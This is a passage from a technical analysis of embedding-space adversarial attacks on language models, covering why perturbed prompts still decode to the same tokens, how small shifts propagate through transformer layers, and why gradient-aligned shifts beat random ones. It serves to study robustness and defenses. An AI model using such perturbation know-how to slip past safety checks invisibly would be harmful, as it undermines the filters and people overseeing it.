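| Typical part of the probe toward one neighbor | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every step moves each token's embedding by less than 0.32, though only slightly less for HarmBench. For most tokens, one step would not change the decoded token even if it pointed straight at the nearest neighbor. TSA took 1.0 to 1.1 rounds on Llama, so one step was usually the entire shift. TIDE averaged 3.15 rounds on its hardest benchmark, which adds up to a shift of at most 0.24 per token.

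The steps also did not point straight at a neighbor. The part of the HarmBench step pointing toward any one token would typically be about 0.005, and the largest across all 128,000 or so tokens would be about 0.02. The scores influence each step's direction, but the step is a weighted sum of just 8 or 16 random probes. Whatever the weights, the part pointing toward a given neighbor would typically be at most three or four times as large as in a single random shift of the same length. The result therefore does not depend much on the assumed embedding length. If the true length were 0.5, the HarmBench step would exceed the safe radius of 0.16 but would still be very unlikely to change the decoded token.

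Gemma 3 1B is a harder case because it has only 1,152 numbers per token and needed an average of 6.3 rounds for HarmBench. Shravan's figures for its table also suggest an embedding length of about 1. Each step moves a token in an 18-token prompt by about 0.41, more than 0.32. Steps from independent probes are nearly at right angles to each other, so six of them move the token by about 1.0 in total. Typically, only about 0.03 of that would be toward any one neighbor, so the prompt should still decode to the same tokens.

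Embedding length varies greatly between models. In GPT-OSS 120B, the average of all the embeddings is a vector of length 21.99, so the embeddings must have an average length of at least that. If the embeddings in the 20B version used in the TSA experiments are similar in length, they were much longer than the steps in those experiments, which had a total length of 1.5.

### The probes may have changed some tokens

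Saglam and Kalogerias reported decoding results only for the optimized embeddings. The probes on Llama were much longer, about 6 times the cautious safe radius for TIDE and 20 times for TSA.

A TSA probe's component toward any one neighboring token is random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the nearest token is 0.63 away, the boundary where decoding switches to that token is halfway, at 0.32, or about 3.2 standard deviations. The probe would cross that boundary about once in 1,300 attempts. Most probes of a short prompt would then decode to the original text, although a few tokens with closer neighbors might change.

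This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed embedding length. If Llama's embeddings had a length of 0.5, a TSA probe would be 12.8 times as long as an embedding, and each token would decode to a different one about 29% of the time, according to the calculation by Jia and colleagues. Almost every probe of an 18-token prompt would then decode to a different text.

The final embeddings can decode to the original tokens even if the search tried vectors that decode to other words. Decoding those vectors too would show whether it did.

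### Small steps, large cells and a loose limit

Saglam and Kalogerias say TSA leaves the tokens unchanged because its steps are short and the cells are large. The cells are large, they say, because about 100,000 tokens fill only a tiny part of a space with at least 1,152 dimensions.

The first reason holds up well for Llama. The second is less convincing, because two tokens can be very close together even in a nearly empty space. Decoding depends on the distance to the nearest neighbor, which has to be measured.

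A cell also extends farther in some directions than in others. It may extend only 0.3 toward the nearest token but without limit in other directions. If all embeddings had the same length, a vector could be multiplied by a million and still decode to the same token. A cell is therefore large in most directions, except the few that lead to close neighbors, so even the probes may stay inside it.

The limit on cosine similarity, which lets the prompt matrix turn by up to 78 degrees, explains very little about why the tokens stay the same. A random shift is nearly at right angles to the original matrix, so it would have to be about 4.9 times as long as the matrix to turn it that far. An 18-token prompt with embeddings of length 1 has a matrix of length 4.2, so the shift would have to be about 21. Ten TSA steps on Llama add up to at most 13, even if they all point the same way, so the limit would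 probably never have come into effect for such a prompt.

The 78-degree limit would not have guaranteed that the tokens stayed the same anyway. According to Shravan, "run" and "RUN" have a cosine of about 0.5, so they are about 60 degrees apart, and a vector could turn from one to the other without reaching the limit. The limit also applies to the matrix as a whole, so a single row could turn more than 78 degrees if the others stayed close to their starting points.

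### Tokens with very close neighbors

Some tokens have much smaller safe radii than others. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbors of a set of test words in six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The nearest neighbors of "run" were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a leading punctuation mark, such as "Run" and ".run". Even "running" and "runner" were further away. A shift across the closest boundary would therefore often change only the capitalization or spacing. Comparing token IDs would detect this, but a person reading the decoded prompt might not notice.

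The spacing of neighboring tokens also varies from token to token within a single embedding table. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many tokens lie within different distances of each token in GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. If the tokens were spread smoothly, the count would grow as a steady power of the distance, or as a power that falls as the distance increases. Around "#" in GPT-2, the count grows roughly as the 53rd power, so reducing the distance by 5% leaves only about one neighbor in 15, which means most of the neighbors are at nearly the same distance. Around "$", the growth rate changes abruptly at distances of 3.8 and 4.0. All four models had tokens whose surroundings were too irregular to fit a smooth surface, and these were often word fragments or tokens that can only start a word.

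Other measurements also show both crowding and isolation. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) reports that in Mistral 7B, about 150 tokens are equally far from a typical token, while many number tokens are isolated. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) shows that the distances between tokens in Pythia and OPT also cluster around a typical value. An average distance describes most tokens well, but not the few with an unusually close neighbor.

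Rare tokens are a likely source of nearly identical embeddings. Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a token almost never appears in the training text, few updates counteract this, and its embedding can end up close to zero. Several near-zero embeddings are then almost identical, so a tiny shift can make one decode as another. Near-zero embeddings also affect ordinary tokens. An embedding of length 1 is about 1 away from a near-zero embedding, so a shift of just over 0.5 towards it can change the decoded token, even if all other neighbors are further away. This applies only when decoding uses Euclidean distance, because cosine similarity ignores length.

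In the extreme case, Africa and Holmes started each new token with the same embedding as the word "thing", so before training no decoding rule could distinguish the new token from "thing". The choice would depend only on which token the program listed first.

The TSA step on HarmBench typically moves an embedding 0.005 toward any one neighbor, so another token would have to be within about 0.01 of the original to create a serious risk of decoding to the wrong token. For embeddings of length 1, that distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.99995. Ordinary English prompts probably contain few tokens with such close neighbors, so it is not surprising that decoding never failed in either paper. That result is only weak evidence about prompts that contain rare tokens.

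### A weak condition

The decoded tokens stay the same as long as no vector crosses into another token's region, so the vectors can move substantially without changing them. Under the assumed length, the HarmBench step changes every token's vector by almost a third of its length, which is also nearly a third of the distance from "run" to "RUN". Much longer random shifts would usually leave the decoded tokens unchanged too.

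Someone who wants to make a larger change can also easily keep the decoded tokens the same by removing the parts of the shift that point toward each token's 100 nearest neighbors. In Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions to work with, and the cell's boundaries with the remaining tokens are further away. Each token's cell contains infinitely many vectors, so infinitely many prompt matrices decode to the same text.

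A more informative test would report the decoding rule and, for each token, how far the shift moves the vector toward each neighbor, as a fraction of the distance to the boundary where decoding switches to that neighbor. A value near 1 would mean that the token almost changed. The estimates above suggest values of a few percent for most tokens in the optimized Llama prompts. This fraction measures how close the vectors came to decoding as other tokens, but not how differently the transformer processes them, since its layers use all 4,096 numbers in each vector and have no boundaries between tokens.

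## How does a small shift travel through the transformer?

A shift to one token's vector changes the vectors for later tokens from the first layer onward, and each subsequent layer stretches, shrinks or rotates the change. In most models these operations are smooth, so a small enough shift changes the output distribution only slightly. The theory gives no useful estimate of how small the shift has to be.

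Multiplying a small shift by a function's slopes closely approximates the shift's effect on the output. For a function with several outputs, the slopes form a table called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input. At (3, 4), the Jacobian of the function (x² + y, xy) has the rows (6, 1) and (4, 3), so a shift of (0.01, 0) changes the two outputs by about 0.06 and 0.04. This first-order approximation leaves out terms that depend on the square of the shift.

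### Adding and rescaling

In models such as Llama 3.1, attention and the feed-forward network each normalize the rows they receive, compute something from them and add the result to the original rows. If F stands for the normalizing and computing together, a row x becomes x + F(x), and a shift s to that row becomes approximately

s + Js

where J is the Jacobian of F at x. The first term is the shift itself, which the addition carries forward unchanged. Engineers call this addition the residual connection. The second term is new and can point in any direction, so it may add to the original shift or partly cancel it.

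Most current models normalize with RMSNorm, which rescales each row to length √d. (It then multiplies each entry by a trained weight, which the formulas here leave out.) Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give its first-order effect on a shift as

(√d / ‖x‖) · (s − (s·x / ‖x‖²) x)

The bracket removes the part of the shift that points along the row. For the row (3, 4), which has length 5, the factor in front is √2/5, or 0.28. The shift (−0.4, 0.3) is at right angles to the row and becomes (−0.11, 0.08). The shift (0.3, 0.4) only makes the row longer, so RMSNorm removes it. The residual connection still carries that second shift forward, and it can matter later because what the layers add is smaller relative to a longer row.

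GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the row's entries, so it removes any shift that adds the same amount to every entry.

Because of the factor √d/‖x‖, a shift's length matters only relative to the length of the embedding it is added to. Llama's embeddings have length 1, and the TSA step on HarmBench prompts moved each one by about a third of its length. A shift of that size at right angles to the embedding turns it by about 17 degrees before the first attention stage. If GPT-OSS 20B's embeddings are as long as those of the 120B version, a step on the same prompts would turn each one by less than one degree. TSA removed all the flagged answers from both models, so the size of this first turn seems to be a poor predictor of the effect on the text.

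### How attention spreads the shift

Attention gives each row i a weighted average of values from that row and earlier ones:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights wᵢⱼ come from applying softmax to scores. Each score is the dot product of a "query" computed from row i and a "key" computed from row j, divided by a constant. A shift to row j changes its key and its value, and a shift to row i changes its query. To first order, the output changes by

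Δyᵢ = Σⱼ Δwᵢⱼ vⱼ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Δvⱼ

The first sum comes from the changed weights and the second from the changed values.

Suppose an attention row has scores of 2.0 and 1.0 for two tokens, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a shift raises the second score by 0.3, the weights become 0.67 and 0.33. With values of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output moves from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.67, 0.33). If the shift also changes the second value to (0, 1.1), the output becomes (0.67, 0.36).

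The first-order rule for the weights, with u for the scores, is

Δwⱼ = wⱼ (Δuⱼ − Σₖ wₖ Δuₖ)

Attention uses softmax to turn scores into weights. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, raising the second score by 0.3 raises its weight by 0.063, close to the 0.059 predicted by a first-order approximation. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the weights. The weights also barely change when one token already has nearly all the weight. With scores of 10 and 0, raising the second by 0.3 changes the weights by less than 0.00002.

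Attention is rarely that concentrated, at least in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Jaca and colleagues measured how evenly its attention heads (the separate attention calculations within each layer) spread their weight, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (spread evenly). The values ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, so this model's attention weights can respond to a shift.

In the prompt "One, two,", suppose someone shifts only the vector for " two", the third row. The first two rows never change, because they come before it. In the first layer, the fourth row, for the final comma, still has its original query, but the key and value for " two" are different, so the fourth row's output changes. That row produces the prediction. From the second layer on, the third and fourth rows both carry a change, and so does the row of every token the model generates afterward.

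Jaca and colleagues tested this route by limiting attention to a window of recent tokens and comparing runs with slightly different prompt embeddings. With a window of one token, the shift could not spread and the runs produced the same text. With slightly larger windows, the texts diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they never diverged, because the window soon contained only generated tokens that were the same in both runs. With large windows, the prompt stayed inside the window and the texts diverged, but later than with the small windows.

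In GPT-OSS, every other layer restricts attention to 128 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In a WildJailbreak prompt of average length (142 tokens), a shift to the first token can reach the last row directly only in the unrestricted layers. In the restricted layers, it has to pass through rows in between.

Each row's attention weights add up to 1, so averaging the changed values cannot move any single output by more than the largest change in a value. But the total shift can grow if several rows copy the same change. If four rows put all their weight on one token and its value moves by 0.1, all four outputs move by 0.1, and the whole output matrix shifts by √4 × 0.1, or 0.2. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that attention to a prompt of n tokens can enlarge a shift by a factor of about √n in this way.

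### The feed-forward network

In Llama 3.1 and many other models, the feed-forward network multiplies each normalized row by two matrices to get two longer vectors, a and b. It then computes

W (SiLU(a) ⊙ b)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, W is a third matrix that brings the result back to length d, and SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. In this way, a controls how much of b gets through. To first order, a shift changes the output by

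W (SiLU(a) ⊙ Δb + SiLU′(a) ⊙ b ⊙ Δa)

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU.

The same shift can therefore have very different effects on different entries. If an entry of a is 1 and the matching entry of b is 2, raising the entry of a by 0.1 changes the product by 0.19. If the entry of a is −6 instead, the same increase changes the product by only about −0.003. Since the row determines which entries are large, the network can amplify a shift in one prompt and almost eliminate it in another.

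Jaca and colleagues calculated the exact Jacobian of this network for each layer of the 1.5-billion-weight model. In every layer, the network lengthened a small shift to its input in at least one direction. The average squared stretch over all directions was also above 1, except in the first few layers. Normalization works against this growth. If earlier layers have made a row ten times longer, the next RMSNorm divides its shift by ten as well.

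### From one layer to all of them

To follow a shift through the whole model, one multiplies it by each layer's Jacobian in turn:

Δ ≈ J_L ⋯ J₂ J₁ s

Here s is the shift to the whole prompt matrix and L is the number of layers. Each Jacobian is a Td × Td matrix, which is 3,072 × 3,072 for "One, two," in GPT-2. After the last layer, the model normalizes the last row once more and computes the logits from it. Changes in the logits then change the probabilities by the same softmax rule as in attention.

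Small changes in a shift's length compound across layers. If each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B lengthened a shift by 10%, it would end up 21 times as long. If each shortened it by 10%, only about 3% of its length would remain. Real layers are less consistent. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) compared the directions in which a layer's most-stretched shifts come out with the directions that the next layer stretches most. In all three models studied, including Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was at or near chance level. Multiplying together every layer's largest stretch therefore greatly overestimates the effect of most shifts.

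### What smoothness guarantees

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer's final state, the last token's row after all the layers, is a real-analytic function of its weights and input embeddings. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it exactly equals a power series (a polynomial that can have infinitely many terms). Sums, products and exponentials are real-analytic, as is division by anything that is never zero. A transformer combines only such operations if its feed-forward network uses a smooth function such as SiLU and its normalization adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

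The output distribution therefore changes continuously. For any chosen tolerance, every small enough shift changes the probabilities by no more than that amount. The first-order formulas also become more accurate as the shift gets smaller.

A random shift almost certainly changes the output distribution at least a little. The model's output depends on its prompt, and a non-constant real-analytic function takes any given value only on a set of zero volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. A random shift has zero probability of landing in that set.

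Some shifts leave the next-token distribution exactly as it was. In GPT-2, the prompt matrix for "One, two," has 3,072 numbers and the final state has 768. A continuous function from 3,072 numbers to 768 must give the same result for some different inputs, so some different prompt matrices produce the same final state and therefore the same distribution.

This is consistent with the paper's title, because the injectivity theorem covers only prompts made of tokens. An injective function never gives the same output for two different inputs. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also assumes that training starts from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, any two different token sequences give different final states with probability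 1. The theorem does not cover two different prompt matrices that decode to the same tokens, and it gives no minimum distance between final states.

Smoothness also does not extend from the probabilities to the text, which changes in jumps when the program chooses a different token. A smooth transformer therefore does not guarantee that Φ, the score of the text in TIDE and TSA, meets the conditions their gradient estimate requires.

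### Why there is no useful limit on the effect

Standard attention can stretch a small shift by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* by showing that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs.

The proof relies on rows that are far apart. For example, if three rows contain one number each, 0, 100 and −100, and the score for two rows is their product, then the first row's scores are all 0. It gives each row a weight of one third, and its output is 0. Raising the first row from 0 to 0.001 changes its scores for the other two to 0.1 and −0.1, and its output rises to about 6.7, more than 6,000 times the size of the shift. This factor grows without limit as the rows move further apart.

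Kim and colleagues note that attention does have a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range. Normalization ensures this in a real transformer, because it limits the length of every row. For prompts of n tokens whose normalized rows have length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant for one attention head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

where ‖V‖ is the largest stretch by the matrix that produces the values, and ‖A‖ is the same quantity for the matrix that produces the scores.

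The limit is finite but very large. In the tested layers of BERT, an older language model, rows had an average length of roughly 15 to 22. With R = 20, n = 100 and both matrix norms set to 1, the formula gives about 7,000 for one layer. Multiplying the limits for twelve such layers gives about 10⁴⁶, which is too large to usefully constrain the effect of a shift of length 1.

Actual stretches are smaller. Castin and colleagues measured the largest stretch for passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In two versions of BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, it grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens. At that rate, a 142-token prompt allows about 1.7 times the stretch of an 18-token prompt. On inputs designed to be sensitive, the stretch grew as the square root, which makes the ratio 2.8. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than the square root.

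*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the limits for standard attention still grow with prompt length and input size. So measurement is the only practical way to find out how much a particular shift changes a particular model's output.

### Kinks, rounding and experts

Some older models are not smooth everywhere because they use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope changes suddenly from 0 to 1 at zero, but its output has no jump, so a small shift still has a small effect. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the feed-forward functions of 18 language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, and found that none used ReLU.

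Computers also round every number. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) shifted prompt embeddings in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by tiny amounts, using 32-bit numbers. In a typical direction, the final state stayed exactly the same until the shift reached about 10⁻¹⁰, and then it jumped. Most of the steps they tried changed nothing, but a few caused changes that were very large relative to the step.

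Rounding distorts measurements of sensitivity. Along the most sensitive direction for one prompt, a single tiny shift seemed to grow by a factor of more than 900. Averaging over 100 runs with a little added noise gave a factor of about 600, close to the 615 calculated from the Jacobian.

These jumps cannot explain TSA's results, because its steps on the same model had a length of 1.3, more than ten billion times the size of those shifts. Models often run with 16-bit numbers, which are much coarser, but TSA's steps are also large compared with the gaps between those numbers. A typical entry in a 4,096-number embedding of length 1 is about 1/64, and numbers near that size are about 0.0001 apart in the common bfloat16 format. The HarmBench step changed a typical entry by about 0.005.

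Expert routing can cause much larger jumps. In GPT-OSS 20B, each feed-forward stage consists of 32 networks called experts. A router scores all 32 for each token, and the layer uses only the four highest-scoring experts, weighting their outputs by a softmax over those four scores.

Suppose the five highest scores are 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.01 and 1.00. The fourth expert then has a weight of 6.5%. If a shift raises the fifth score by 0.02, the fifth expert replaces the fourth at almost the same weight. About 6.5% of the stage's output now comes from a different network, however small the shift that caused the swap. The fourth expert's weight can never exceed 25%, so the other three always provide at least three quarters of the output. The size of the change in output also depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ.

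A sub-lexical perturbation can change which experts the router selects, because the boundaries where the router changes experts are unrelated to the boundaries of token cells. As long as the selected experts stay the same, GPT-OSS has no such jumps, but it still has kinks because OpenAI also clamps some values in the feed-forward network, cutting them off at a fixed limit. Nikolaou and colleagues count GPT-OSS among the smooth models, but they checked only the type of function in its feed-forward network, not its router. A sub-lexical perturbation can also change the output text without routing, since TSA worked on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 14B, which have no experts.

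### Measurements across layers

Several experiments have tracked how differences between prompts develop from layer to layer, but some of them changed the tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last token's row across prompts to find the closest pair at each layer. The table gives the smallest distances they found in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompts compared (different tokens) | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
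|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 passages of text and code | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Same translation task, different separators | 0.694 | 1.632 | 4.202 |
| Same addition task, different separators | 0.789 | 2.126 | 8.245 |
| Different openings, then "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |

The last figure in the first row appears as 1.274 elsewhere in the paper. The distances grow with depth in every row of the table, although the closest pair may not be the same at each depth. The last three rows show that a large difference in the final state does not always change the answer. The prompts about the fox all led to "dog", yet their final states were at least 6.2 apart.

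Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, also changed the text, using typos, random characters, synonyms, replaced words or tokens, and shuffled tokens. In each layer, they compared GPT-2's rows for the original and changed text. Typos and random characters made the rows least similar, while shuffling tokens kept them comparatively similar. Typos often change the number of tokens, so some of the difference comes from comparing rows for different parts of the text. These text changes are much larger than a shift within a token's cell.

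Jaca and colleagues shifted one token's vector slightly in the 1.5-billion-weight model. The shift grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed at about the same size through the middle of the model and shrank in the last layers. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. They suggest that the model mixes information from the context in the middle layers and settles on a next token in the last ones. How much a shift matters also depends on the length of the token's vector. If the shift doubles while the vector becomes ten times longer, the shift has only a fifth of its earlier influence after the next normalization.

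In the middle layers, the size of the change was almost exactly proportional to the length of the original shift, as the first-order formulas predict. But the shifts in the main experiments were only about 0.0004 long. The TSA steps on Llama were more than 3,000 times as long, so the formulas may predict their effect only roughly.

Fernando and Guitchounts calculated exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each Llama Jacobian is 4,096 by 4,096, which covers only one token's vector, so it leaves out changes that pass between tokens. In Llama's first five layers, the most stretched direction grew about a million times as much as the least stretched one. The ratio fell to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rose again to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve layers.

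They then multiplied the layers together and estimated how many directions carried most of the change to the end of the model. Llama's last layer alone had about 436 such directions out of 4,096, while all 32 layers together had about 7. Gemma 4 E4B had about 6 after 42 layers. OLMo 3 had about 326 before training, when its weights were random, and about 42 afterward. This suggests that the narrowing comes largely from training rather than the transformer's design.

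Islam and colleagues found a similarly uneven response in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the prompt "The capital of France is". A shift to the embeddings grew by a factor of 615 along the most sensitive direction and 31 along the fiftieth most sensitive. Along the least sensitive of the 4,096 directions, it shrank to about three billionths of its original length. If the response stays proportional to the shift, a shift of 0.01 along the most sensitive direction moves the final state by about 6, which is nearly the distance between the final states of the closest pair of prompts about the fox.

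## Why does the direction of a shift matter more than its size?

A shift to a prompt matrix consists of thousands of small changes to individual numbers. If these changes all push an output the same way, their effects add up. In a random shift, about half the changes push one way and half the other, so their effects mostly cancel. For a 15-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, a shift in the most effective direction has about 248 times the first-order effect of a random shift of the same length.

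### Small changes that add up

The argument comes from research on images, where tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make a neural network misidentify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this happens because neural networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Many researchers had suspected that the networks responded too irregularly.

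Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and someone may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the sum as much as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. If the weights have an average size of m, the sum rises by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and weights of size 1, it rises by 1 for 100 pixels and by 100 for 10,000 pixels. If they instead choose each sign by tossing a coin, each pixel still changes by 0.01, but the sum typically changes by only 0.1 for 100 pixels and 1 for 10,000 pixels.

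Over a short distance, a neural network behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with its gradient as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore changed every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and called this the fast gradient sign method. GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, misidentified one picture after a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. With ε at 0.25, another network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits.

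They also tried to protect that type of network by training it on altered images. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, and the error rate on gradient-sign images was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on gradient-sign images reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so the network learned little about that direction from it.

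### The factor of √D

The same reasoning works for embeddings, with the L2 norm as the measure of size. Let D be the number of entries in the prompt matrix, and let g be the gradient of a single output, such as the gap between two logits. To first order, a shift s of length r changes that output by

g·s = r ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the shift and the gradient. If the shift points along the gradient, cos θ is 1 and the change is r‖g‖.

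A random shift is equally likely to point in any direction, so its cosine with the gradient is typically about 1/√D in magnitude and is negative as often as positive. The typical change is therefore about r‖g‖/√D, and a shift of the same size aligned with the gradient has √D times as much effect.

A prompt of 15 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has D = 61,440, so √D is about 248. If an aligned shift of length 0.1 raised the gap between two logits by 5, a random shift of the same length would typically change it by only 0.02. By the same formula, a random shift would need a length of about 25 to have the same effect as the aligned one. This ratio, √D, grows with the prompt, from 55 for "One, two," in the smallest GPT-2 to 763 for a 142-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. For many outputs at once, such as the whole final state, √D is only an upper limit on the ratio, because a random shift can change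 them in many ways at the same time.

A shift benefits even from partial alignment with the most effective direction. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied shifts limited to combinations of m random directions in a D-dimensional space. They proved that if the boundary between the two answers is nearly flat, the shortest such shift that changes a classifier's answer is about √(D/m) times as long as the shortest one possible. When m is 1% of D, the predicted factor is 10. In four tests on image networks, the measured factor was on average 4 to 10% higher than predicted.

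By this rule, a step built from eight random probes, as in most of the TIDE and TSA experiments, has at most about √8 (2.8) times the first-order effect of a random shift of the same length.

### Where the formula fails

The factor of √D assumes that the gradient stays the same along the whole shift. This is a much stronger assumption for the random shift, which has to be 248 times as long to have the same effect. Over that distance, even a slightly curved boundary can bend well away from a flat one. Fawzi and colleagues' proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5D times the distance from the input to the boundary, which is more than 300,000 times for the 15-token prompt. The boundaries of their image networks seemed flat enough in the two-dimensional slices they plotted, but this is little evidence about language models.

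The gradient can also change quickly along an aligned shift. Some networks divide their input space into many regions, and the output is exactly linear within each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in image networks even a short shift crosses between regions, and that a shift in the gradient-sign direction crosses more of them than one in a random direction. This is a serious problem for the linear explanation, although the gradient-sign method still works.

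The effect of a shift is also limited because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If a token already has a probability of 0.999, a shift that favors it further can change the logits a lot but barely change the output distribution. The factor of 248 is therefore reliable only for very short shifts, and the effect of longer ones has to be measured in experiments.

### An attack with a total length of 0.1

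One such experiment comes from research on teaching a model new tasks without making it forget earlier ones. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on six tasks in sequence with a method called AdvCL, then attacked the trained models by shifting the prompts' embeddings.

The main attack, PGD, computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the embeddings and moves the embeddings in the direction that increases the error. If the L2 norm of the whole shift exceeds a set limit of 0.1, the program shortens the shift to fit. Unlike TIDE and TSA, PGD needs access to the model's weights.

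The shifted embeddings were decoded by cosine similarity to check whether the attack had changed any tokens. The margin in the table is a shifted vector's cosine similarity to its original token minus its highest cosine similarity to any other token.

| Task | Average shift, whole prompt | Average shift per token | Tokens changed | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | 0.047 | 0.0075 | 0% | 0.078 |
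| Emotions in tweets | 0.038 | 0.0067 | 0% | 0.133 |
| News topics | 0.045 | 0.0046 | 0% | 0.078 |
| Logical inference | 0.047 | 0.0030 | 0% | 0.075 |
| One-sentence summaries | 0.051 | 0.0013 | 0% | 0.073 |
| Headlines | 0.057 | 0.0013 | 0% | 0.073 |

No token changed in any task. The measured shifts were only about half the budget, although under the published formula a single step should use all of it.

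The margins depend more on the embedding table than on the attack. If the embeddings have a length of about 1, as estimated for the 1B model in the same family, a shift of 0.0075 turns a vector by less than half a degree. The shifted vector's cosine with its original token's embedding stays almost exactly 1, so a margin of 0.073 means that some token in the prompts has a neighbor with a cosine of about 0.93. Two pairs of tasks share the same smallest margin, which suggests that the same close neighbors determine it each time.

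The vector would have to turn about 11 degrees to decode to that neighbor, and that turn requires a shift of at least 0.19. Applying the whole budget of 0.1 to that one token would not be enough.

When Liu and colleagues trained the model on the tasks in an alternative order, without any of AdvCL's additions, the attack still lowered its average score from 53.15 to 32.34. The score averages accuracy on the four classification tasks and overlap with a reference text on the other two. Adding smoothing, which trains the model on embeddings shifted in harmful directions, raised the attacked score to 39.63, and the full method raised it to 42.12.

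The decoding test used a single gradient step. Liu and colleagues don't state how many steps the attack behind these scores used, and some of their other attacks used five or ten. The number of steps should make little difference to decoding if the attack kept to the same budget, because by the estimate above, a shift of length 0.1 is too short to reach the closest neighbor.

A TSA step on Llama 3.1 8B has a length of 1.3, which is 13 times the whole budget of this attack. The comparison is loose, since the models differ and making answers wrong may be easier than making harmful answers harmless. Still, it suggests that a short shift can have a large effect when the attacker has the exact gradient.

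### Random and optimized shifts of equal length

Liu and colleagues also tested random shifts of length 0.1, which would make an ideal comparison, but they published only the average score over five attacks: PGD with five and ten steps, the gradient-sign method, random shifts and edits to the text. In the default task order, that average was 37.47, compared with 55.21 without an attack. If the random shifts did no harm, the other four attacks would have averaged 33.0. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the published average.

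A model trained with random shifts of length 0.1 scored 55.14 on ordinary prompts, almost the same as the 55.21 for a model trained without shifts. A model trained with gradient-based shifts of the same length scored 55.90. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a short random shift barely changes what the model computes.

Adding random noise to embeddings during training is an older idea. Jain and colleagues introduced the best-known version, NEFTune, in 2024 and reported that it improved instruction fine-tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. This suggests that the noise didn't hide the prompts' meaning, since a model could hardly learn from them if it did. The result is only weak evidence about ordinary models, because training with noise may itself teach a model to ignore it.

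RESTA, the defense that adds noise to a prompt's embeddings, also relies on the difference between random and chosen shifts. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) introduces it to disrupt an attacker's changes while keeping the prompt's meaning. According to the paper, too much noise may turn the embeddings away from directions that carry that meaning.

Chan and colleagues compared random and optimized changes more directly, but they replaced whole tokens. At each chosen position, they used the gradient to list the 50 replacements likely to make the text hardest for the model to predict, tried each one, and kept the most damaging. They then put random tokens in the same positions. The optimized replacements did more damage in all six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. The comparison controls for the number and position of the changes but not their size, since some replacement embeddings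 are farther from the original than others. The optimized replacements also had an advantage beyond the gradient, because they were selected by testing each candidate.

### Plateaus inside the model

Other researchers have shifted the vectors inside a model and often found that small changes have very little effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the residual stream, the vectors that each layer receives and adds to. They took the last token's vector after the first layer for two different prompts, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and ran the rest of the model from 50 points along the way.

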